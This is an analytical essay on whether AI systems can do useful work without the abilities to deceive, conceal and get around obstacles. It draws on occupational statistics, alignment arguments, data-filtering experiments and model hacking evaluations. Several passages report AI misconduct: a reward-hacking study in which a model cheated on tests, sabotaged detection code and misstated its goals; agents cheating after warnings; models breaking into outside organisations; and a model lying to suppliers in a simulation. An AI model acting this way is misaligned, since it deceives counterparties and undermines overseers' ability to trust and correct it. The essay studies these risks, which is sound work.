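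Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating, but their effect depended heavily on how a teammate's cheat was labeled in the record. After reading the same warning, which named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label and 82% cheated when it was already marked as accepted.

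## How many jobs need these abilities

Nobody publishes a count of the jobs that involve hiding things, misleading people or getting past obstacles. Their share of US jobs can be estimated from O*NET, a government database that rates what each occupation requires, and the government's yearly employment figures for each occupation. The estimate can fall almost anywhere between less than 1% of jobs and nearly all of them, depending on what it means for a job to "need" an ability.

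### What the US database of occupations records

The database describes every occupation with the same list of features. QualityInfo's *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*, from Oregon's employment department, puts the number at 277. Much of the information comes from workers themselves.

Negotiation is on the list, but O*NET's *Negotiation* defines it as "bringing others together and trying to reconcile differences", which covers honest compromise as well as bluffing. On a scale of 0 to 100, asking a manager for different hours is at level 28, agreeing a price with a wholesaler is at 57, and working on a treaty as an ambassador is at 85. According to Singulariki's *Negotiation*, a web page that republishes the ratings, the occupation that relies most on negotiation is arbitrators and mediators, who aren't supposed to seek an advantage over anyone.

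The same site lists negotiation as important in 257 of 894 occupations, or 29%. The share of workers may differ, because each occupation counts equally whether it has a few hundred workers or millions.

Retail salespeople make up one of the largest occupations. In 2024, O*NET's *Soft Skills* gave them 63 out of 100 for the importance of negotiation and 72 for persuasion, although most shops sell at fixed prices. The scores may be fair, since a shop assistant who calms a customer upset about a late delivery is reconciling differences, but they aren't evidence that shop assistants bluff.

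The ratings for conflict and competition have similar problems. Workers report how often they have to face conflict, and Singulariki's *Conflict Situations* gives an average of 2.88 out of 5 across occupations. But workers can face conflict without misleading anyone, as when a passenger shouts at a bus driver. Singulariki's *Level of Competition* gives an average of 3.04, but the question also covers workers who only have to be aware of competitive pressure.

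The closest match for circumvention in 2024 was probably the work style "persistence", which O*NET's *Browse by Work Styles* described as persistence "in the face of obstacles". That description fits both a nurse who keeps trying a broken scanner and one who gives up and scans a copy of the patient's bar code on the doorframe. It also doesn't distinguish obstacles that are faults from obstacles that are controls.

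The O*NET database doesn't list deception or concealment as skills, and none of its broader categories seems to cover them. Even its definition of *Detectives and Criminal Investigators* includes only investigating suspected crimes, not hiding one's identity, though narcotics detective is among the job titles listed for that occupation.

This gap does not show that the abilities are rare. The National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), in a review of the database, pointed out that everyone who uses it has to describe jobs with the features its designers chose. A developer who treated the list as a specification for an AI worker would wrongly conclude that no job needs deception, even undercover police work. Adding a question about deception might not help much. Koppel and colleagues found hospital staff reluctant to talk about skipping safety steps, and people would probably be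 no more willing to tell a government survey that they mislead customers.

Data on how people use AI systems have the same problem, because researchers often sort conversations by matching them to the database's tasks. Singulariki does this with conversations with Claude, and puts detectives at the 48th percentile for how far their tasks overlap with what AI does. Summarising a witness statement and inventing a background for an undercover officer could both count towards that figure. So the data show roughly in which occupations people use AI, but not whether they use it to deceive anyone.

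### A count of jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts US employment in May 2025 at 155.5 million. The table lists the occupations that best fit three kinds of work: defeating an opponent, regularly bluffing or keeping secrets, and getting around faults. The second kind has a narrow version and a wide version that includes everyone in the narrow one.

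| Kind of work | Occupations counted | Jobs | Share of jobs | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeating an opponent | Information security analysts (190,650), detectives (114,430), private detectives (35,580), lawyers (754,500) | 1,095,160 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Regular bluffing or secrecy, narrow | Sales representatives for services (2,371,490) and for wholesalers and manufacturers (1,522,990), estate agents and brokers (239,470), buyers (491,430), purchasing managers (84,320), sales managers (637,080) | 5,346,780 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
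| Regular bluffing or secrecy, wide | All sales jobs except cashiers (10,334,890), all managers (11,132,700), buyers (491,430) | 21,959,020 | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Getting around faults | Registered nurses (3,379,720), computer jobs other than security analysts (4,637,070), installation, maintenance and repair (6,086,190) | 14,102,980 | 9.1% | 11.8% |

The last column measures work by pay because the separability argument concerns economically valuable work, and a headcount treats a cashier's job and a lawyer's as equally valuable. Pay is calculated by multiplying the number of people in each occupation by their average annual wage, assuming everyone works full time. All three kinds of work pay better than average, so they make up a larger share of total pay than of jobs.

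The totals look far more precise than they are, mainly because they depend on which occupations are included. The bureau surveys about 1.1 million workplaces, and roughly a third of them don't respond, but the errors from sampling and nonresponse are trivial by comparison.

Most people in the "defeating an opponent" group probably don't do that kind of work. Lawyers make up more than two thirds of the group, and many of them write wills or contracts and never go to court. Crime scene investigators who photograph evidence are counted together with officers who buy drugs under a false name. Most information security analysts defend networks rather than attack them. The government counts penetration testers separately, in a leftover category of 435,370 computer workers, so the number of analysts is only a stand-in for the number of testers.

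If a quarter of the group did this work, they would hold less than 0.2% of jobs. The bureau leaves out the self-employed and the partners in many law firms, including some of the country's most experienced litigators, but counting them is unlikely to offset the three-quarters of the group excluded here.

The largest omission from the bureau's figures is the armed forces. *Professional Deception* (Rowe and Rrushi, 2016) discusses three prominent areas in which most societies accept deception by professionals, and it cites many books on deception in war and some on conjuring and marketing. The table already includes some marketing jobs, and there are too few stage magicians to affect the total. But the United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, and the military's purpose is to defeat opponents who resist. Counting all of them would more than double the first group,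 to about 1.5% of a workforce that included them. Many are cooks, clerks and mechanics, however, so this would overstate the number of jobs that need these abilities, as counting every lawyer does.

**Regular bluffing or secrecy.** The wide version is about four times the size of the narrow one, mainly because it includes all managers. Nearly every manager keeps something from somebody, such as a colleague's salary or a planned redundancy, so the wide version is a fair guess at how many jobs involve regular concealment. It is a poor guess at how many involve bluffing, because it includes people who run nurseries and funeral homes, as well as 3.9 million retail salespeople, who seldom haggle.

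The narrow version fits bluffing better, because most of these people negotiate prices or terms. The representatives for services include 489,570 people who sell or trade securities and other financial products. But the narrow version leaves out other people who bargain for a living. An insurance claims adjuster, for example, may settle a claim without revealing the most the company would pay, and there are 324,230 adjusters and similar staff.

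**Getting around faults.** This count is the least reliable of the three, because it is wrong in both directions. Most repair work removes an obstacle rather than getting around it, as when a mechanic replaces a broken pump, so much of the 6.1 million doesn't belong. The count also leaves out nearly everyone else who copes with things that don't work, such as a cashier who types in a number when a bar code won't scan, or a teacher who draws a map on the board because the projector has failed. Nurses are included largely because researchers have followed them around hospitals and recorded their workarounds. Similar studies of warehouses and schools might well find as many, and there is no obvious upper limit below the whole workforce.

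The three groups together, using the wide version of the second, include 37.2 million jobs, or 24% of employment and about 35% of pay. These figures are not reliable, because they count a nurse with a dead battery and a detective with a false name as the same thing.

### Guard labour

In the 2000s the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev made a better-known count that also came to roughly a quarter of the US labour force. They counted what they called guard labour, work that keeps order and protects property instead of producing goods or services. It includes soldiers, police officers, prison officers, private guards, and supervisors who make sure other employees do their jobs.

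The resemblance to the 24% above is a coincidence. Guard labour mostly involves imposing controls, while the abilities discussed here are for getting past them. A penetration tester, for example, might be hired to break into a building that a night guard protects. Guards also tend to work openly, since much of a uniform's benefit comes from being visible, and supervisors who check timesheets don't usually hide what they're doing.

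The two counts overlap. Both include detectives and many managers, though for different reasons. Bowles and Jayadev were interested in a manager's power over her staff, while the table includes her because of what she may hide from staff and suppliers. Security guards, patrol officers and prison officers together held only 2.3 million jobs in May 2025, about 1.5% of the total. Most of a guard labour figure as high as a quarter of workers must therefore come from other jobs, mainly supervisory ones such as foremen and office supervisors. The figure doesn't show that a quarter of workers need to be good at deception.

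### Whether selling takes deception

Sales jobs make up nearly half of the wide group, so it matters whether selling requires misleading people. Many people seem to think it does. *Deception as competence* (Gunia and Levine, 2019) examined how people judge liars in different occupations. First, 204 people rated 32 occupations on how much each relies on high-pressure persuasion to get an immediate sale, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works. Salespeople, advertisers and travel agents scored highest, and librarians, machine operators and chemists lowest.

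In one experiment, participants read about Julie, who had added $10 to the cost of a taxi ride when claiming it back from her employer. The researchers told some participants that she was a salesperson or an investment banker, and others that she had a different kind of job, such as accountant. Participants thought her more competent if she worked in sales or banking. Padding an expense claim costs the employer money and doesn't sell anything, so they apparently took the lie as a sign of a general talent for deception.

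In another story, James's boss loved sailing. Some participants read that James falsely said he loved it too, and others read that he admitted he didn't care for it. The first group expected him to do better than the second group did if he moved into a job that involved a lot of selling.

The researchers also had people watch a laboratory game in which a player could earn more by lying to a partner, at the partner's expense. The observers then said how likely they would be to hire that player for each of six jobs. They favoured liars for sales, investment banking and advertising, and honest players for consulting, accounting and non-profit management. Participants still tended to hire liars for a selling task when their own money was at stake, according to Chicago Booth's *Why you may be prone to hiring a liar*.

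All of this concerns what people believe about deception. Testing whether it helps would require comparing the sales of honest and dishonest representatives, preferably over long enough for customers to discover the deception and stop buying. Gunia and Levine themselves say that these views are often stereotypes and that much selling, even high-pressure selling, involves no deception, as Poets&Quants (2019) reported. The evidence on whether deception helps in bargaining is mixed.

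If managers prefer to hire liars for sales jobs because they believe lying helps sell, sales departments will contain more liars than other departments, even if lying doesn't increase sales. A survey that found a lot of lying in sales would then be weak evidence that the work requires it. The same mistaken belief might also lead an employer to ask for a machine that is willing to mislead customers.

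Surveys of lying in daily life suggest another reason to be cautious about averages. In 2010 Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster reported on a survey of 1,000 American adults, who said they had told an average of 1.65 lies each in the previous 24 hours. But about 60% said they had told none, and roughly 5% accounted for about half of all the lies. In *A Few Prolific Liars* (2015), Serota and Levine reported a similar pattern in Britain. These figures include lies to family and friends, and they depend on people being truthful about their lies.

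Averages for an occupation don't show how lying varies within it, and it probably varies from worker to worker. Suppose that one car dealer in ten lies to every customer and the other nine never lie. An average would make the whole trade look somewhat dishonest and hide the fact that nine dealers in ten make a living without lying. That fact would suggest that the job can be done honestly, though perhaps less profitably. The nine may also be capable of lying, but a survey of what people do can't show whether they are.

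### Rare or common

One could argue that few jobs need these abilities. The first group in the table makes up under 1% of jobs, even counting lawyers who write wills. The second group is larger, but its workers spend little of their week bluffing. If the 14% of workers in the wide version spent 5% of their time on it, that would be about 0.7% of all working time, and 5% seems high for jobs such as running a nursery.

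Most of them could also stop bluffing without losing their jobs. A buyer can keep her price limit private without saying anything false. Workarounds are common, but fetching sheets from another ward takes no cunning, and employers could reduce the need for workarounds by fixing their equipment. On this view, a few occupations depend on deceiving or outwitting people, and the rest need only discretion and common sense.

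This case uses "need" in the strictest sense, that nobody could do the job without the ability. This definition helps a developer work out which customers would require a specially guarded system. It is less useful for predicting what customers will ask for, because people buy plenty of abilities they could manage without.

One argument that these abilities are commonly needed is based on counting the jobs that require them instead of the hours spent using them. In a single week, a supermarket manager might keep quiet about planned redundancies, let a supplier think he is ready to go elsewhere when he isn't, and get the tills working after the network fails. Each may take him only an hour, but the supermarket hired one person to do all of it and would notice if he could do none of these things.

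Occupations not usually thought of as deceptive can also involve concealment or deception. Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs, and some of them look after people with dementia. An aide who tells a frightened man that his wife is out shopping, when she died years ago, is deceiving him, though many people would think it kind. Some of the country's 2.6 million customer service staff may have a refund limit that they aren't supposed to reveal. Cashiers need the related skill of spotting false identity cards.

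Adding these three occupations raises the total from 24% of jobs to 30%, and it is hard to decide which others to leave out. The higher figure relies on a looser meaning of "need", in which occasional use is enough. A critic could reply that most aides and cashiers do these things rarely and not especially well, so the count is a poor measure of how many jobs require much skill.

The case becomes broader still if it includes abilities that come with general competence, like the server engineer's knowledge of how to break in. Nearly every job that involves other people would then qualify too, though employment figures can't test this. Even an honest receptionist, for example, can tell what callers believe and what they will accept.

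Both sides could accept every number in the table and still disagree about how large a loss makes an ability necessary. A receptionist who couldn't bluff would hardly be worse at her job, but if a buyer who spends $50 million a year paid 1% more because she couldn't bluff, it would cost her employer $500,000.

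## Whether an AI system could do useful work without these abilities

Employment figures describe people, who learn to bluff as part of a buyer's job. Developers have more control over what an AI system learns. They might leave an ability out or remove it later, so that the system cannot use it. Or they might keep the ability and train the system not to use it. That may be good enough, but it is a different kind of safety because it relies on the system being unwilling rather than unable.

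### Deception as a fact about the world

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2023 that developers can't simply leave deceptiveness out of an AI system. Whether a lie would help a system reach its goal depends on facts about the world, such as what people believe and how closely they check. A system that is good at finding useful facts and acting on them will also tend to find out when a lie would help.

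Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent never to tell a supplier anything false, and never to consider what suppliers believe. The agent still looks for patterns in past deals, tries small variations and repeats whatever works. After a few months it finds that prices fall if it asks about 10,000 units before ordering 500, so it always asks about 10,000 first. The suppliers think a large customer is coming and quote low prices. The agent hasn't said anything false, and it hasn't deceived anyone in the strict sense, since it never intended to cause a false belief. But the suppliers are as misled as if a human buyer had planned the trick.

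The company could ban large enquiries once somebody noticed. But the same habits might then lead the agent to something else, such as forwarding a competitor's old price list without the date. The company can't get rid of the habits, because much of good buying is looking for patterns and repeating what works.

Soares compares this to building a system that knows a lot of science but believes the Earth is flat. Maintaining the false belief is easy while the system knows little. Once it has learned enough geometry and geography, it may work out the truth from the lengths of shadows in two cities, as Eratosthenes did, and nobody can prevent this without taking away the geometry. Developers may not see the correct belief forming, because the system can learn about shadows, maps and triangles gradually, on thousands of unrelated problems, then combine what it learned in one step. In the same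 way, a developer who watches for early signs of deception in training may see none.

He doubts that punishing deceptive behaviour in training would be enough to make a system honest, but he doesn't rule out an honest system. Developers could give a system goals that deception wouldn't serve, though he thinks this amounts to solving the hardest part of making AI safe. Or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless habits combine in a harmful way.

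### Honesty as a goal

Some people who replied to Soares thought he had pictured honesty as a censor that blocks certain thoughts, which a clever system would eventually think its way around. A system that cared about honesty would use its intelligence to be honest. It would check each plan from several angles for ways it might mislead someone, and reject any plan meant to gain the benefits of lying without technically lying. One commenter pointed out that deception is a relation between a system and a person, so the system can treat a misled person as a bad result and avoid it by ordinary planning. A purchasing agent that planned this way would notice that its low quotes depended on a mistake, and tell the suppliers that it wanted 500 units.

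Others doubted that anyone knows how to build this. Trainers can punish only the lies they catch, so the system may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. A system also has to understand people fairly well before it can have the goal of being honest with them, and by then it may already be able to deceive them.

I think caring about honesty is the best answer to Soares's worry, but it doesn't make useful work separable from the ability to deceive. To check whether an enquiry would mislead a supplier, the agent has to know what suppliers infer from enquiries. A skilled deceiver needs the same knowledge, so an agent that is honest in this way is able to deceive and chooses not to.

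### Projects that nobody can script

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, researchers at the same institute, argued in 2024 that very large projects need a system that pursues its goal robustly. They meant work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer, where people can describe the result they want but not the steps to reach it.

They distinguish goals about outcomes from constraints on conduct. Write *a* for a system's early actions, *s* for the later state of the world and *g* for its goal. The goal is about outcomes if

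*I*(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ *ε*

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much you learn about one thing by knowing another, and *ε* is a small number. The formula means that once you know the outcome, learning what the system did gives you almost no further information about whether it met its goal. Curing a cancer is such a goal, because you can judge success by examining the patients. But to judge whether a system kept to a constraint such as "never lie to the ethics board", you need to know what it told the board, and the patients' health years later is almost irrelevant.

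The obstacles in a large project are too varied to foresee, so the system has to work out answers as it goes, which requires judging which routes lead to the result. Gillen and Barnett conclude that a system that has got past a hundred different obstacles will probably get past the next one of roughly the same kind. The same ability applies to both faults and controls, so a system that is good at finding another way when a machine breaks will also be good at finding another way when a person says no, unless something else holds it back.

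They accept that constraints can restrain a system, but think simple ones tend to fail under pressure. A system banned from making false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. A better constraint would have to refer to results, such as whether somebody's beliefs became less accurate after talking to the system, but developers find that kind harder to train reliably.

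They also argue that such a system must learn facts and skills that nobody taught it. A person could approve each new subject, but would need to understand the research well enough to know what it required, and the work might not go much faster than it does now. This need to learn seems to me the most damaging point for separability, because a system that lacks an ability at the start may have learned it by the end.

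Carlsmith's example of a usefully specialised system was also a cancer researcher, but without skill at hacking or persuasion. The disagreement is partly about how much of the research one system would do. A system that predicted how proteins fold for a laboratory run by people would meet few unexpected obstacles, while one that ran a ten-year programme would have to deal with all of the programme's obstacles, including uncooperative colleagues. Most jobs are much closer to the first case, so Gillen and Barnett's argument is little help in judging whether a machine could answer a shop's emails without learning to scheme.

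### Weaker goals and narrower systems

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that people use "goal-directed" for very different things. A thermostat is slightly goal-directed, while a system that would buy research, influence culture and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is extremely so. Many useful systems could lie in between, reliably producing a result in familiar conditions without looking for new ways to achieve it. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, go north", and has no tendency to do anything more ambitious than tidy up.

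She also thinks customers might prefer such systems. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If extreme pursuit of a goal tends to cause damage, customers will suffer some of it, which gives them a reason to buy a less extreme system.

One reader replied that the robot's rules would fail as soon as somebody stood in the hallway or the owner asked for help with a dinner party. A system that stopped at every missing sheet or flat battery would also be of little use on a hospital ward. But fetching sheets from another unit takes only a little searching for new routes, far less than taking over a hospital would. Grace argues that these are matters of degree, and that someone would have to measure how much goal-directedness a job needs and how much is dangerous. Showing the direction of the pressure does not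 answer either question.

The engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest case for specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought people should picture advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent with plans of its own. The industry mostly develops services, each of which performs a limited task with the resources it has been given, then stops. Even developing new AI systems can be divided up in this way. A hospital could have one service that reads scans, another that drafts letters and another that plans rotas. Together they would cover much of the hospital's work. The scan reader would never have had the ability to deceive, so nobody would need to remove it.

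Carlsmith gave several reasons to expect general systems to win out over narrow ones, and developers have mostly built general systems, as he feared. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is sold mainly for writing software. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* also advertises it for slide decks and data analysis, and reports that it matched the more general GPT-5.2 on a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. This doesn't refute Drexler, since a company may sell a general system because it is cheaper or more convenient than many narrow ones. But it does show that a product sold mainly for one kind of work may be able to do many others.

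### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The best experimental evidence that an AI system's abilities can be separated comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons, and compared them with a model of the same design trained on the unfiltered text.

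The researchers first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded all the others, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version changed only the final stage of training, where a small model checked the suspicious documents and kept those that seemed to be ordinary science. This roughly halved the number discarded at that stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

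The researchers tested the models with questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. An existing multiple-choice test was easy to game. Each question had four options, so guessing should get 25% right, but always choosing the longest answer got 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, which measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance.

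Outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge in 53 subjects, physical common sense, reading comprehension and predicting everyday events.

The missing knowledge was also hard to add later. The researchers trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still failed to learn much of it. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it, usually failed within several hundred steps. An attacker with enough computing power could train for longer, but would need suitable text. The collection used in the experiment was part of a set of tests and materials that cost more than $200,000 to make.

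So developers can leave out at least one dangerous kind of knowledge without noticeable harm to the rest. But these were small models, well behind the best of their time, and they answered questions instead of carrying out long tasks. Filtering also did nothing to stop a model from using what it was shown. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied passage together. A filtered system that can search the web may therefore be ignorant only until it looks something up, as Gillen and Barnett would expect. (A person who can find the page could also read it without the system's help, so for misuse by people this matters less.)

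The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would work better than filtering alone, but it brought no clear improvement. Further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Filtering training data would probably not work as well for bluffing or persuasion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Two other groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to resist it.

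People hide things and mislead each other in novels, court reports, football commentary and advice on buying a car, whereas a method for altering a virus appears in only a few specialised papers. If a developer removed every document that shows concealment or deception from the training data, the system would hardly understand people. It would be bad at ordinary work, such as a receptionist's, as well as at lying. Hacking probably falls somewhere in between. Instructions for particular attacks are distinctive enough to filter out, but much of the underlying knowledge is about how programs go wrong, and a programmer can find that in any bug report.

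### Hacking skill as a by-product of coding

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and the same improvements that made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

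A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned weaknesses it found in Firefox into a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment. In another test, the company ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten targets, and Opus 4.6 took control of none. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

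A gap between two abilities at one level of competence may only mean that one develops before the other. In March, Opus 4.6 could find and repair weaknesses but could hardly ever exploit them. Someone who tested it then could reasonably have concluded that defensive and offensive skill are separable, but that conclusion would have been out of date within weeks.

Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but it hasn't described a controlled experiment that would support its statement. Even if the model was "not explicitly trained" to hack, its training text could have included thousands of descriptions of attacks. Finding out what general progress contributed would require training two models that differ only in how much security material is in their training data, then comparing their coding and hacking. The evidence that the model can hack is stronger than the evidence about how it learned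 to. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found that, when told to and given network access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. This makes it less likely that the models' security skill is an accident of one company's methods, but it doesn't show whether the skill comes from general progress in AI or from both companies training on security problems.

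OpenAI's account of its own models gives special training a larger role. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex brought a solid advance in coding and new security risks. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI said that it had trained the model to identify weaknesses in software. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster 'Agentic' Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* adds that OpenAI had not trained any earlier model directly to do this.

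But an earlier model had already helped with such work. *GPT-5.2-Codex*, from OpenAI, describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. He tried several times to get the model to work out the flaw by examining the repair, without success. He then prompted it many more times, and his research led to the discovery of three new weaknesses, which the React team published in December 2025. A skilled person was guiding the model, so the case shows less independence than Mythos Preview's overnight attacks. Still, if Pulse 2.0 is right, the model had this much ability before OpenAI began training for it directly.

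Both accounts could be true. General coding skill seems to bring some hacking skill with it, and special training can add more. The hacking skill that comes with general coding matters more for whether the two skills can be separated, because a developer can cancel special training much more easily than it can stop improving its models' coding.

Anthropic has tried to reduce a model's hacking ability while preserving its other abilities. It said in *Claude Opus 4.7*, released about a week after Mythos Preview, that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 still did better than Opus 4.6 across a range of tests. It was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the experiment. Anthropic evidently didn't rely on the experiment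 alone, because it released the model with additional safeguards. Opus 4.7 was later one of three Anthropic models that broke into outside organisations during badly configured tests, so it still had enough skill for at least one real intrusion.

### Restricting who can use the ability

Developers that can't remove an ability may limit who can use it. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI was planning to release a similar model through a programme for approved users.

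OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains why the company checks the user as well as the request. Someone who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to repair the code or attack a system that runs it. Refusing all such requests would obstruct honest security staff, but accepting them all would help intruders. OpenAI therefore trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, uses automatic filters to look for misuse, and gives trusted defenders more freedom.

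OpenAI says that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but refusing them doesn't erase what the model has learned. The model was clearly capable of advanced cyber tasks in the UK government's tests, which ran without OpenAI's filters.

Refusals and access lists are a sensible protection against people who want to misuse a model, though some of those people will get round these measures by posing as legitimate testers. The measures do much less about the danger in Carlsmith's argument, because a rule about which customers may request an attack does not restrain a system that attacks without being asked. The separability argument requires a system that is unable to attack, and a system that refuses such requests may still have the ability.

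O'Brien and colleagues suggest a form of restricted access that comes closer to what the argument needs. A developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. Closing the database would remove the model's access to that knowledge. This could work well for facts about viruses. It is much harder to imagine for hacking or negotiation, because a developer can't put a skill like spotting an opponent's mistake in a database and then take it away.

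### Able but unwilling

If a useful system will often have these abilities, what it tends to do with them becomes more important. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, suggests that a developer can change this tendency while leaving the abilities intact. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew it could cheat on, rewarding it whenever the tests appeared to pass. One way to cheat was to end the program early with a signal that everything had gone well.

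At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project like their own, which would help detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals and gave misleading accounts of its goals.

In another version, the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model which cheats against instructions learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, and so misbehaves in other ways too, while one that has permission learns only how to cheat.

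Authorisation makes a similar difference to people. A penetration tester who breaks into buildings under contract every week gets better at it but doesn't usually become a burglar. The comparison has limits. The researchers chose tasks that allowed cheating and supplied the methods for it, and ordinary training might have different effects. Their remedy also leaves a customer who wants working software with a model that is very good at faking it. And permission reduced the other misconduct without eliminating it, and what remained would be a serious problem in a human tester with access to a bank.

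Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave and sets a stricter standard of honesty than most human professions do. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through white lies. It may withhold information. It may also argue one side of a case or play a character at a user's request, because these aren't sincere assertions. The rule covers only Claude's own assertions. Whether Claude should help with a task that involves deception depends on the likely harm, so it may build a deceptive scenario for a safety test but shouldn't help somebody manipulate a victim.

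Under these rules, Claude could do some of the work in the earlier cases but not all of it. It could help write a fake invoice for a bank's authorised red team test. It could not ring a landlord and invent a job and an income, as a fair housing tester does, because it would be lying to the landlord in its own voice. In a negotiation, it could not give a false figure for its client's limit, although an American lawyer ordinarily may. It would have to refuse to discuss the limit, like the lawyer who never talks about his authority.

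Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should not, by default, mislead the user, either by saying something it knows to be false or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic's rule on concealment leaves more room for silence. Users can override OpenAI's default, for instance to play a game that involves bluffing. Because the rule is framed around the user, it doesn't obviously protect a landlord or supplier the assistant is talking to. That protection would have to come from the document's separate rules against harm and illegal conduct.

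Neither approach is clearly better for every job. A firm that sends an AI system to bargain would probably get more latitude under OpenAI's wording, while the people it bargained with would prefer Anthropic's. Anthropic's rule is also easier to apply when several agents and companies are exchanging emails, because a model doesn't have to work out who counts as the user before deciding whether to tell the truth.

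Neither document guarantees what a model will do. The constitution plainly forbids the lies that Claude Opus 5.5 told its suppliers in Andon Labs' vending simulation, and two OpenAI models covered by the same Model Spec behaved quite differently in that simulation.
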